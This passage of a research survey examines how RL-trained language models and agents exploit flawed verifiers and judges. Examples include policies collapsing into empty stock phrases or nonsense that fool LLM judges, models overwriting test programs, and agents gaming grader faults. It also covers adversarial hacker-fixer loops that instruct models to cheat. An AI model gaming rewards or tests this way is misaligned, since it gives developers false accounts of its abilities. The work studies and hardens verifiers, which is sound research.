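Fine-tuning made the 1.5B model a better classifier but a much worse source of reward. On answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the training reward rose sharply while the true reward, which the researchers estimated with GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. The 55.6% in the table was measured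 before this collapse, so it does not reflect the drop.

Huang and colleagues then submitted 13 kinds of nonsense and manipulation to each verifier. Generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, often accepted some of them. Discriminative verifiers return only the verdict. The two that the researchers tested, both versions of xVerify, each accepted at most about 1% in every category for which the main results give a figure. The researchers suggest that generative verifiers are easier to manipulate because an answer can influence the reasoning they write.

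When one of the discriminative verifiers, xVerify with 3 billion parameters, was used in training, the gap between training reward and true reward never exceeded 0.004. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems was still at its peak of 21.7% at step 550. This is encouraging, but it comes from one run with one verifier. General-verifier, which is generative, also remained reliable in training, so a verifier's reliability doesn't depend only on its type.

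The nonsense tests also did not predict which generative verifier the policy would exploit. The untrained verifier accepted meaningless text 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one 10.6%, yet the policy used meaningless text only against the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the untrained verifier. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because printing a symbol takes no skill. The policy may not have produced the right nonsense on enough prompts before the run ended.

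### A judge that rewarded empty replies

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a more complete collapse in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and became stock phrases that introduced a solution without giving one, which the judge kept accepting. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same phrase.

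The researchers then gave ten replies with no content to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. On VerifyBench, a set of ordinary answers with human labels, Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time, so testing it only on ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem.

Huang and colleagues tested the same model with their own nonsense answers and fooled it only 1.2% of the time. Their answers were different, but the judge's instructions probably explain much of the gap. Their standard prompt for untrained judges leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsense. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the acceptance rate dropped from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often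 needs the question to decide whether an answer is right.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. With a smaller Qwen judge, this raised the acceptance rate on grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train a judge on examples of the fault. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the replies with no content, and its agreement with human labels remained high.

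Most of that improvement came from the ordinary examples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the contentless replies before fine-tuning, while a judge that other researchers had already fine-tuned from it on the original 160,000 examples accepted 1.1%. The added sentences mainly removed the remaining weak spots, where that judge still accepted up to 11.5% of the replies.

The researchers tested the new judge only on fixed replies and didn't train a policy on it. Work by Li, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, suggests what might happen if they did. Five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on known triggers prevented the collapses, but a new search found other triggers that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

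### Reaching and repeating a trigger

The experiments' results differ mainly because of what a policy must do to earn an undeserved reward. The policy must first produce the trigger for that reward by chance, since GRPO can reinforce only what appears in a rollout, and the trigger must then work again on other prompts.

| Verifier | What it wrongly accepts | Works on other prompts? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
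| Weak unit tests | Particular wrong programs | Rarely | False positives stay at about 15% of rewarded rollouts |
| Label-only logic check | A list of the given labels | Yes | True reward stalls from about step 250 |
| Fine-tuned generative judge | A symbol or meaningless text | Yes | True reward falls after about step 450 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | The opening of a solution | Yes | Collapse |

The weak tests were the easiest to exploit at the start of training, because the model already wrote incorrect programs that passed them. But each of those programs earned reward on only one problem. A response containing only the opening phrase of a solution could be reused across problems. It was also easy to reach, because a policy that explains its work often begins with such a phrase and only has to stop early.

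Lists of labels were probably rare at first. The released OLMo-3-7B model, a close relative of the policy that Helff and colleagues trained, produced none in 1,000 tasks. Their rarity would explain why nothing went wrong for 250 steps. It also suggests that a verifier's fault isn't necessarily safe just because it is rarely triggered at first. Lists would have had the most influence on tasks where no rollout found the rule, and Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage leaves out the groups of rollouts for those tasks.

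A list also does less damage than an empty reply, at least at first. If the policy uses lists only where it can't find a rule, as the OpenAI models mostly do, it can still solve the easier tasks. But longer training might replace the rules too, because a list always passes and a rule sometimes fails. The gap in Helff and colleagues' run was still widening when they stopped training.

An experiment by Khalifa, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, varied how easily models could find an exploit, which was to overwrite the program that tested their code. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned the exploit, and their true reward stalled. Six models were first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. Two of these six began to use it within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. The numbers are too small to show that the examples made the exploit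 more common, but the examples may have made it start sooner and do more harm.

### What 58 studies show together

Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed work up to September 2026, similarly argue that the kind of error decides whether training is merely delayed or collapses, while the error rate affects the size of the loss. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough" and Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive because the first team flipped rewards at random and the second used the model's own mistakes as answer keys. The kind of error also explains why corrections for known error rates work in some experiments and fail in others. El Mansouri and colleagues' large losses from random errors are compatible with Rad and colleagues' prediction of slower learning, which assumes no KL penalty and unlimited training.

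However, the survey's main claim is partly true by definition. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and an error that meets this condition will almost inevitably spread. A developer therefore needs to recognise exploitable errors before training, but the survey offers no reliable way to do so when the verifier's faults are unknown.

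A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers only roughly indicates how well it will work as a reward. In one experiment in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But Qwen2.5-72B scored above 94% on VerifyBench and still rewarded empty replies. Higher accuracy may also improve training only slightly. xVerify is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

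A verifier's error rates can also change as the policy improves. In another study, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has yet measured such a change directly during reinforcement learning for judges with reference answers.

Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, while Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise J. J has better theoretical support when errors are random, because precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. Neither metric measures whether a policy can learn to trigger the errors.

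### What researchers should report

Many studies describe their verifier too briefly for anyone to reproduce its errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that every study should publish. The main ones are:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, and separately the grader for the final benchmarks |
| Errors | FPR and FNR on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool a judge |
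| Training | The true reward beside the training reward, the best and the final checkpoint, pass@k, and the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random rewards, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Data | Checks of the answer keys, and the verdicts and code |

The experiments with natural faults show why it matters which checkpoints and measures are reported, and how many runs and models are tested. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an exploited verifier looks slightly better than the rule-based checker when judged by the best checkpoint, but the true reward and the benchmark accuracy of later checkpoints both show that training collapsed. Zhang repeated each comparison with several seeds and three model families, whereas Helff and colleagues' training result comes from one model and one run per check.

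The protocol leaves out the number of times a policy sees each prompt. This number could matter a great deal for faults tied to a single task, because a policy that sees a prompt three times has far less opportunity to learn a particular wrong program than one that sees it thirty times.

The true reward is also hard to measure when no exact checker exists. Huang and colleagues measured it with GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human labels on ordinary answers but also accepts some replies with no content. In the run where the policy exploited the verifier, the true reward may therefore have fallen more steeply than they measured.

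### Where the evidence is thin

Of the 46 training studies, 44 use Qwen models. The studies mostly cover mathematics, and their policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of results, not their size, because the studies differ too much in models, budgets and standards of correctness.

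The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents. The survey found audits of finished systems, but no study of training with the verifiers that check agents' work. In one such audit, 13 leading models exploited faults in the graders of tool-use tasks at rates between 0% and 22.3%. Meta has described how one of its own verifiers was exploited during training, but its account includes no learning curves or comparison run. An agent's attempt can contain dozens of actions, which gives a policy more ways to trigger a fault in the verifier, but the agent may also have to get more details right before the verifier accepts anything. No controlled experiment has yet shown which effect is stronger.

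## Test sets of valid and invalid attempts for agent verifiers

The simplest invalid attempt is to do nothing. A verifier that accepts it can't be checking whether the agent did any work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 146 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by sending messages and changing a company's database. Doing nothing earned full marks on 23 of the tasks, or 16%.

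All 23 are airline tasks in which the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, as it should when the airline's rules forbid what the customer wants. The official verifier compares the final database with the reference version. On some tasks it also checks the agent's messages for certain information, but these 23 require none. An agent that does nothing therefore passes, with the same score as one that explains the rules to the customer.

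τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, which had already gone through an outside audit and repairs, as Zhang and colleagues note. Those repairs did not keep this fault out of the newer benchmark.

A verifier that rejects an empty attempt may still accept other invalid attempts. On another 33 tasks, the official verifier rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss, such as the reference solution with one step removed or one detail slightly changed. On average, it rejected only 53% of the near misses on those tasks. A verifier that rejects everything also passes the empty-attempt test, so a useful test set needs valid attempts too.

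### How VerifierBench builds its cases

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set for testing verifiers that AI agents write. (It is unrelated to VerifyBench, the set of labelled answers used to test judges.) An agent receives a task's instructions and environment, but no reference solution, and writes a program that should accept every valid attempt and reject every invalid one.

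The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95 of them the verifier checks function calls, in 80 it checks what happened in an environment such as a customer database, and in 47 it checks code patches from SWE-bench Verified. Like Meta's altered oracle trajectories and Xin's certified rewrites, the cases have known verdicts because of how the researchers made them:

| Kind of case | Correct verdict | Cases | How it is made |
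|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Accept | 222 | Taken from the benchmark |
| Cosmetic variant | Accept | 840 | Formatting or another irrelevant detail changed |
| Alternative solution | Accept | 504 | A different implementation or route that the task allows |
| Unfinished start | Reject | 222 | The initial state, or another outcome with the work undone |
| Partial solution | Reject | 999 | A required argument, action or change removed |
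| Near miss | Reject | 907 | A value that matters altered |
| Regression | Reject | 501 | A new failure or side effect added |
| Attack | Reject | 798 | A missing check exploited, a sign of success faked, or the verifier tampered with |

To check the labels, Yin and colleagues ran each benchmark's own verifier on every case and investigated any verdict that disagreed with the label. They repeated the runs to look for unstable verdicts. They also introduced 1,410 faults into these verifiers, such as a deleted check, and confirmed that at least one case exposed each fault.

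After these checks, they dropped 45 of the original 267 tasks because the official verifier was faulty. The dropped tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For 35 of those 37, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

On the remaining tasks, every label matches the official verdict. This is good evidence against careless mistakes in the cases, but the label and the official verifier can still share an error. If a permitted solution is marked wrong in both, comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

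The main score is J multiplied by 100 and averaged over tasks, with missing verdicts counted as errors. The table gives five of the 19 models tested with the same agent software:

| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | Attacks accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% | 0.54 |
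| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% | 0.53 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 3.7% | 0.11 |

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid attempts than at accepting valid ones. The verifiers accepted the smallest share of valid attempts on tasks with an environment, where the average was 28%, compared with 79% for function calls. An environment usually offers more ways to complete a task, so a model probably has more chances to write a check that rules out a valid one.

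A verifier's resistance to attacks means little without its acceptance rate for valid attempts. On the environment tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of valid attempts.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Many of the generated verifiers rejected every attempt, valid or invalid. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Astra under four settings, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every case for their task. These verifiers produced more than 93% of all wrong rejections.

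About a third of Astra's verifiers accepted nothing, and the rest accepted well over 90% of valid attempts, so almost none had a recall near the average of about two thirds. A training run that used these verifiers would get no signal on about a third of its tasks.

A single unnecessary condition can make a verifier reject valid attempts. In one banking task, the agent has to submit a customer's credit-card application and record why an account is closing. Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid attempts used the lookup, so the verifier rejected them all.

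Astra had tried to test this verifier with its own valid attempt. That attempt didn't use the lookup, and it failed anyway because the agent had used up its allowance for running the environment. Astra submitted the verifier without having seen it accept any attempt.

In other cases the tests passed but could not reveal the mistake. Two verifiers for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib rejected any patch that changed files in a certain folder, although the task allowed such changes. Astra's test patches changed files elsewhere, so they did not trigger the rejection. Someone who wrongly believes a solution must take one form tends to write both the verifier and its tests around that form.

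Yin and colleagues traced failures in 16 verifiers to faults of this kind. Half of the verifiers had passed their own authors' tests. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain known failures, so the count doesn't show how common each fault is.

### The same task from a different starting point

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, tested whether a verifier still works when the data behind a task changes. Their 97 tasks run on copies of four web services: the issue tracker Linear, the messaging app Slack, the file store Box and a calendar. They use four kinds of cases:

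- Natural outcomes are 556 final states that agents really left behind, of which 452 are successes and 104 are failures.
- Unfinished runs pair a complete run with an earlier state from it.
- Legitimate alternatives differ from the first solution in a way the instruction permits.
- Typed failures start from a successful outcome and break one known requirement, such as the right person, value or set of files.

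Written rules for each task supply the labels. To check the labels, Ning and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge 195 outcomes without showing it the rules' verdicts. Astra agreed with the rules on 191 of the 192 outcomes it could decide. But no people took part in this review, and they had used a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to develop the rules, so the two models may share misreadings that a person would notice.

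In the main experiment, two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote 96 verifiers, two for each of 48 tasks. Ning and colleagues then changed the starting data without changing the instruction or the verifier. One instruction asks the agent to assign a garden plot to a new person and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when Pro wrote its verifiers and "Dormant" in the changed data. One of Pro's verifiers had stored "Active" as the required answer, so it rejected attempts that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that switched it to active.

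The researchers also replayed a solution that had been correct for the original data. Each change made the old solution wrong, so a verifier that accepted the replay had failed to notice the new requirement. The table counts the verifiers that made no mistakes:

| Cases that the verifier had to judge correctly | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes for the original data | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
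| All outcomes for the changed data | 83 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| All outcomes for the changed data and the replay | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

The average balanced accuracy on the changed data was 93.2% for Flash and 90.4% for Pro, but about one verifier in six failed at least one case in the last row. The test is still fairly easy to pass because it has few cases per task. A verifier with an independent 95% chance of judging each case correctly would get all four cases for a task right 81% of the time, but all 22 cases in a typical VerifierBench set only 32% of the time.

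One of Pro's verifiers correctly judged all 12 ordinary outcomes for a file-sorting task but then accepted a wrong replay. The task required the agent to find every data file with certain contents, and the changed data included one more such file. The verifier opened that file but read only its outer layer and missed the record inside, so it counted eight required files instead of nine. None of the 12 outcomes had tested this case.

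A single wrong verdict can also spoil the work that a verifier is supposed to protect. Ning and colleagues used Pro's verifiers to decide when agents could deliver their results. After a rejection, the agent received a message that the check had not accepted its work, and it could continue up to twice. Each verifier controlled two runs, one from a finished attempt and one from an earlier point:

| Verifier's record on the task's test cases | Verifiers | Both runs delivered correctly |
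|---|---|---|
| No errors | 33 | 32 |
| At least one error | 11 | 1 |

In one run, the agent correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the verifier rejected the result. The agent responded by moving two issues to the old team, and the verifier accepted the new result.

The contrast in the table is large, but it comes from only 22 groups of related tasks, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The analysis also depends on labelled cases for the exact data the agents worked with. The verifiers brought no benefit here. From the earlier starting points, agents that were only told to continue checking their work delivered 42 of 44 results correctly, compared with 33 of 44 when verifiers controlled them.

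### Labels taken from official verdicts

Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, also has a coding agent write verifiers. It gives the agent a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules for fields such as banking, and nine principles for writing checks. The researchers scored these verifiers against the verdicts of each benchmark's official verifier.

They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

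κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each accept half of all attempts, they would agree on half by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a wrong one. With the same language model, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, and the best of seven general-purpose agent programs scored 0.73. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Veritas scored 0.47, compared with 0.39.

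Official verdicts make poor labels when the official verifier is wrong, because a generated verifier then loses points for correctly rejecting a bad attempt that the official one accepts. Zhang and colleagues tested for this fault on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, by removing one block of changes at a time from each task's reference patch. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still earned full marks.

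The researchers therefore tried to remove faulty labels first. On τ²-bench, they used only tasks whose official verifier had passed a set of altered solutions. On Terminal-Bench and a related science benchmark, they damaged the reference solutions or their output files and ran the official tests. The tests accepted 90 of the 279 altered versions, but in 33 of those the alteration had made no real difference. The researchers reviewed the other 57 by hand and excluded 15 that broke a requirement.

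This review covered only the altered versions that the official tests accepted. The 189 that the tests rejected stayed in the set as wrong attempts, although a damaged file doesn't always break a task. If the tests rejected some of these unfairly, a generated verifier that correctly accepted them would lose points. VerifierBench is better protected against this because its researchers settled each label before running the official verifier, so they could investigate disagreements in both directions.

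The main weakness of Veritas is again excessive strictness, and label errors probably don't explain it. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are the attempts least likely to be mislabeled. The ranking of the systems is less certain. Two identical runs of Claude Code, the runner-up on τ²-bench, differed in κ by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead over it.

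### Altered outputs from scientific software

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had people check their labels in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In their tasks, an agent sees examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs, then writes a new program that should behave the same way. The hidden program might simulate a circuit or generate the shape of a gear. The verifier runs both programs on new inputs and compares the outputs, allowing small numerical differences and harmless format changes.

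Li and colleagues tested this comparison in three rounds:

| Round | Invalid outputs accepted | Valid outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests during development | 0 of 28,808 | 0 of 7,065 |
| New alterations after the verifier was final | 3 of 800 | 6 of 400 |
| Blind review by people | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

The perfect result in the first row is the least informative, despite the large number of cases. The researchers used those cases to set the verifier's tolerances and improve its comparison of shapes, so they were not an independent test. The second round used 100 different tasks and new kinds of alteration. In all six wrong rejections, the alteration left the surface unchanged but divided it into triangles differently. These six were a quarter of the 24 valid shape alterations in the set, a weakness that is not visible in the overall rate of 1.5%.

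For the third round, two people judged one valid and one invalid output from each of the 100 tasks without seeing the expected verdict. They agreed with each other on 192 of the 200 outputs. After settling their differences, they upheld 196 of the original labels, or 98%. Against the settled judgments, the verifier made two false positives and two false negatives.

So the labels contained as many errors as the verdicts. If the second round had the same 2% rate of label errors, about 24 of its 1,200 labels would be wrong, more than the nine disagreements the researchers counted. An error rate well below 1% therefore can't be trusted unless somebody has checked the labels to the same precision. The reviewed figure is also rough, since a 95% confidence interval for two errors in 100 reaches about 7%.

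### Errors in human labels

Real attempts are harder to label than altered outputs, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, worked with agents that click and type their way through websites. Their Universal Verifier uses a language model to judge the screenshots and actions:

1. It writes a list of success criteria from the task alone. If it saw the attempt first, it might fit the criteria to what the agent did.
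2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and selects the most relevant ones. A crucial detail may appear only briefly in the middle of a long run.
3. It scores the criteria, trusting the screenshots over the agent's own claims.
4. It looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
5. It gives a score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got the intended result.

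An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page may get full marks for its work and still fail the task. People who label attempts also have to distinguish the agent's work from the outcome, or two careful labellers will give opposite labels even when they agree on what happened.

Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Its FPR was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and 45% for WebVoyager's judge. Those two judges normally use older language models, but Rosset and colleagues credit the improvement to their verifier's combined design. They developed that design through 32 rounds of changes scored against human labels. Scores on any attempts that guided those changes would overstate the final version's accuracy, as scores on the stress tests did in Li and colleagues' audit.

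Matching the agreement between people is a sensible goal, but it leaves room for many errors. In AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 web-agent attempts labelled by experts, two people agreed on 89.3% of attempts. Suppose each person makes a mistake with probability e, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.107, which gives e ≈ 5.7%.

Suppose a perfect verifier judges 1,000 attempts, of which 50 are successes, and one such person labels the attempts. The person correctly labels about 47 of the successes but also labels about 54 of the 950 failures as successes. The verifier accepts only 47 of the 101 attempts labeled as successes, so its measured recall is 47%. Its measured precision falls much less, to 94%.

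This calculation is only an illustration, because real labelling mistakes probably cluster on confusing attempts. It does show why labelled successes are worth checking again when real successes are rare. It also suggests that label errors alone can't explain the low precision of most judges on AgentRewardBench, none of which exceeded 70%. Mistakes of this size would lower a perfect judge's measured precision by only about 6 points.

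Some disagreements have no correct answer until someone sets a standard. An agent might book the right table through OpenTable when the user mentioned Resy, or report a price of $5.95 as $6. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would accept both results, since the agent has achieved their main purpose. A company that has to use a particular booking service would label the first case a failure.

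### How many cases a test needs

A verifier that makes no mistakes on a small test can still have a harmful error rate. If its true FPR is f, the probability that it correctly rejects n independent invalid attempts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest FPR that the result leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 100 invalid cases and no false positives, this 95% upper bound is 2.95%. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the tested system succeeds. If the system solves 5% of its tasks and the verifier has a recall of 95%, then 4.75% of all attempts are correct and accepted, while up to 2.8% are wrong and accepted, so as many as 37% of the accepted attempts could be wrong.

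| Invalid cases, none accepted | Upper bound on FPR | Wrong share of accepted attempts, system solves 5% | Same, system solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 17% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.0% | 0.1% |

To show that at most a tenth of the weak system's accepted attempts are wrong, a developer would need to test the verifier on about 540 invalid cases and find no false positives. For the system that solves half its tasks, 100 cases are more than enough.

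The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and cases from the same task usually aren't. Ten altered versions of one reference solution may all depend on the same faulty check. A thousand cases made from 100 tasks can therefore carry much less information than a thousand from different tasks. In an extreme example, most of the wrong rejections in VerifierBench came from verifiers that rejected everything for one task.

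When every task has its own verifier, the pooled count is little help in judging any one of them. VerifierBench has about 15 invalid cases per task, and a verifier that rejects all 15 could still have an FPR of 18%. The full set of 3,427 invalid cases can be used to measure how reliably a model writes verifiers, but a developer who wants to use a particular verifier needs more cases for that task.

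### Why altered cases don't give the error rate on real attempts

Even thousands of independent altered cases would not be enough to estimate the FPR on real attempts, because the bound applies only to the mix of failures in the test, and an agent's mix may differ.

Ning and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They compared programs that DeepSeek Flash wrote with Flash acting as a judge, which looked up the relevant data itself for each attempt. They tested both on natural outcomes and on typed failures in which the agent's set of items was wrong:

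| | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Natural outcomes: J | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Wrong sets of items: FPR | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Wrong sets of items: recall | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Wrong sets of items: J | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The judge was better on natural outcomes but worse on the altered ones. Its J of 0.98 on natural outcomes means its FPR and FNR add up to 2%, so its FPR on natural failures was at most 2%, compared with 31.7% on wrong sets of items. A developer who used only the altered cases would have overestimated the judge's FPR on natural failures more than fifteenfold and might have chosen the program instead.

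The altered cases still revealed a real weakness in the verifier, which would matter for an agent that often picks the wrong set of items. They can be used to measure the verifier's error rate on each kind of failure, but measuring how often each kind occurs requires a sample of the agent's own attempts.

In the scientific tasks, the proportions were also far from those in the test. Of 2,781 real attempts that produced a runnable program, 685 passed and 1,591 gave the same output for different inputs. About three quarters of the failures were of this one crude kind, which a separate check catches. The 2% FPR came from a human review of mostly subtle alterations, so the rate for these attempts may well be lower. It could just as easily be higher if agents fail in ways that no designer included.

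However, collecting natural failures can take many attempts. Ning and colleagues started with 776 attempts and found only 107 distinct failed final states. At that rate, collecting the 540 invalid cases from the earlier calculation would take about 3,900 attempts, and somebody would have to label them. When a system rarely succeeds, valid attempts are scarce instead, so recall is the harder rate to measure. If training changes how a policy fails, the developer also has to draw and label a new sample.

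## Finding and repairing verifiers that accept wrong solutions

A test set of altered solutions covers only the failures that its designer thought of. Researchers can also have a language model try to get wrong solutions past the verifier. Each wrong solution that gets through points to a check that needs repair, but a stricter check may also reject correct solutions.

Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, and a repair lowers the FPR to 5% but raises the FNR to 30%. J falls from 0.70 to 0.65. A system that solves 40% of its tasks would score 48% before the repair, which is 8 points too high, and 31% after it, which is 9 points too low.

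A repaired verifier must therefore reject the wrong solution that prompted the repair and still accept correct solutions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, attacked its own verifiers and ran each new check against both the attack and the reference solutions.

Checking tests against a single reference solution gives only weak protection against false negatives. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reference does everything the task requires but also contains choices that the task leaves open. A test written from the reference alone may require those choices, and the reference will always pass it. Yao and colleagues therefore write new tests from the task description and use the reference only to confirm the expected results.

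### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search and the repair with three language-model agents:

1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round and sees summaries of its failed ones.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and edits the verifier to reject it.
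3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If the edited verifier accepts its work, the repair stays. If not, the system discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in one round, or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code for most of the run. Fixers working on different tasks share repairs to common code.

The researchers first measured how often such repairs are needed. They told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without showing them the verifiers. The models found wrong solutions that the verifiers accepted for 323 tasks (16%). A follow-up paper from October 2026 gives 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) but the same number of successful attacks (3,632), so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 of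 89 tasks to 47.

They then ran the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in all three roles, and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the verifiers without seeing them. The verifiers accepted 39.2% of its attacks before the repairs and 16.7% after. When the attacker also received a description of a published exploit, the acceptance rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The repairs also reduced acceptance of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%, a drop of about one in seven.

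Zhong and colleagues conclude that the loop preserves honest performance, but an 11-point drop hardly supports that for Terminal-Bench. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which rejected solutions that had reasonably changed the objective. Some of the other lost passes may have been honest mistakes that the old verifier missed, so rejecting them would be an improvement. The researchers didn't separate these from correct solutions that were wrongly rejected.

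Variants of the loop show the same trade-off. The first row below pools the original results from three experiments, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Terminal-Bench verifiers | Attacks accepted | Attacks with a published exploit accepted | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Hacker reads the verifier, fixers share repairs | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |
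| Hacker reads the verifier, no sharing | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Hacker can't read the verifier, fixers share repairs | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |

The full loop blocked the most attacks but also rejected the most honest work. The last variant hardly affected honest attempts, but published exploits succeeded slightly more often than before. That rise was 7.8 points, and unlikely to be due to chance, when counting only attacks that a judge confirmed as exploits.

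### A repair loop without an honest solver

An experiment on KernelBench shows that the solver helps detect fixes that block legitimate methods. In this benchmark, a model writes a graphics processor program that must compute the right result faster than a standard version. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution. The reference never used the standard method of loading custom code shown in the task instructions, so the fixer could block that method without the loop detecting it.

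After the loop finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked it to relax the verifier as little as possible. They applied the same changes to its earlier versions. The figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one task, which uses the same verifier program as the other tasks.

| Verifier | Attacks accepted | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% |
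| Round 5, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 61% | 98% |
| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 98% |

At round 5, the verifier blocked every attack largely because it rejected everything. Relaxing it let honest solutions pass again, but also let most of the successful attacks back through. By round 13, the loop had added checks that could distinguish attacks from honest solutions, but the attack figures alone would not have shown this improvement. The published result, in which 0% of attacks succeed and 98% of honest solutions pass, depends on relaxing the verifier after the loop.

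The experiments on both benchmarks cost about $5,000 in model calls, including the variants and the final attacks.

### Review, replay and a fresh solve

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, changed the loop in two ways. Before it starts, they move the verifier into a separate container and copy across only the files it needs to grade. Each repair must then pass three checks:

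- **Patch review** rejects a repair that weakens an existing check or changes what the task asks for.
- **Replay** runs the repaired verifier on a stored collection of honest solutions, and it has to accept all of them.
- **A fresh solve** gives the original task to a new agent that sees neither the attack, the verifier nor the reference. If it passes, its solution joins the collection when the system can replay it.

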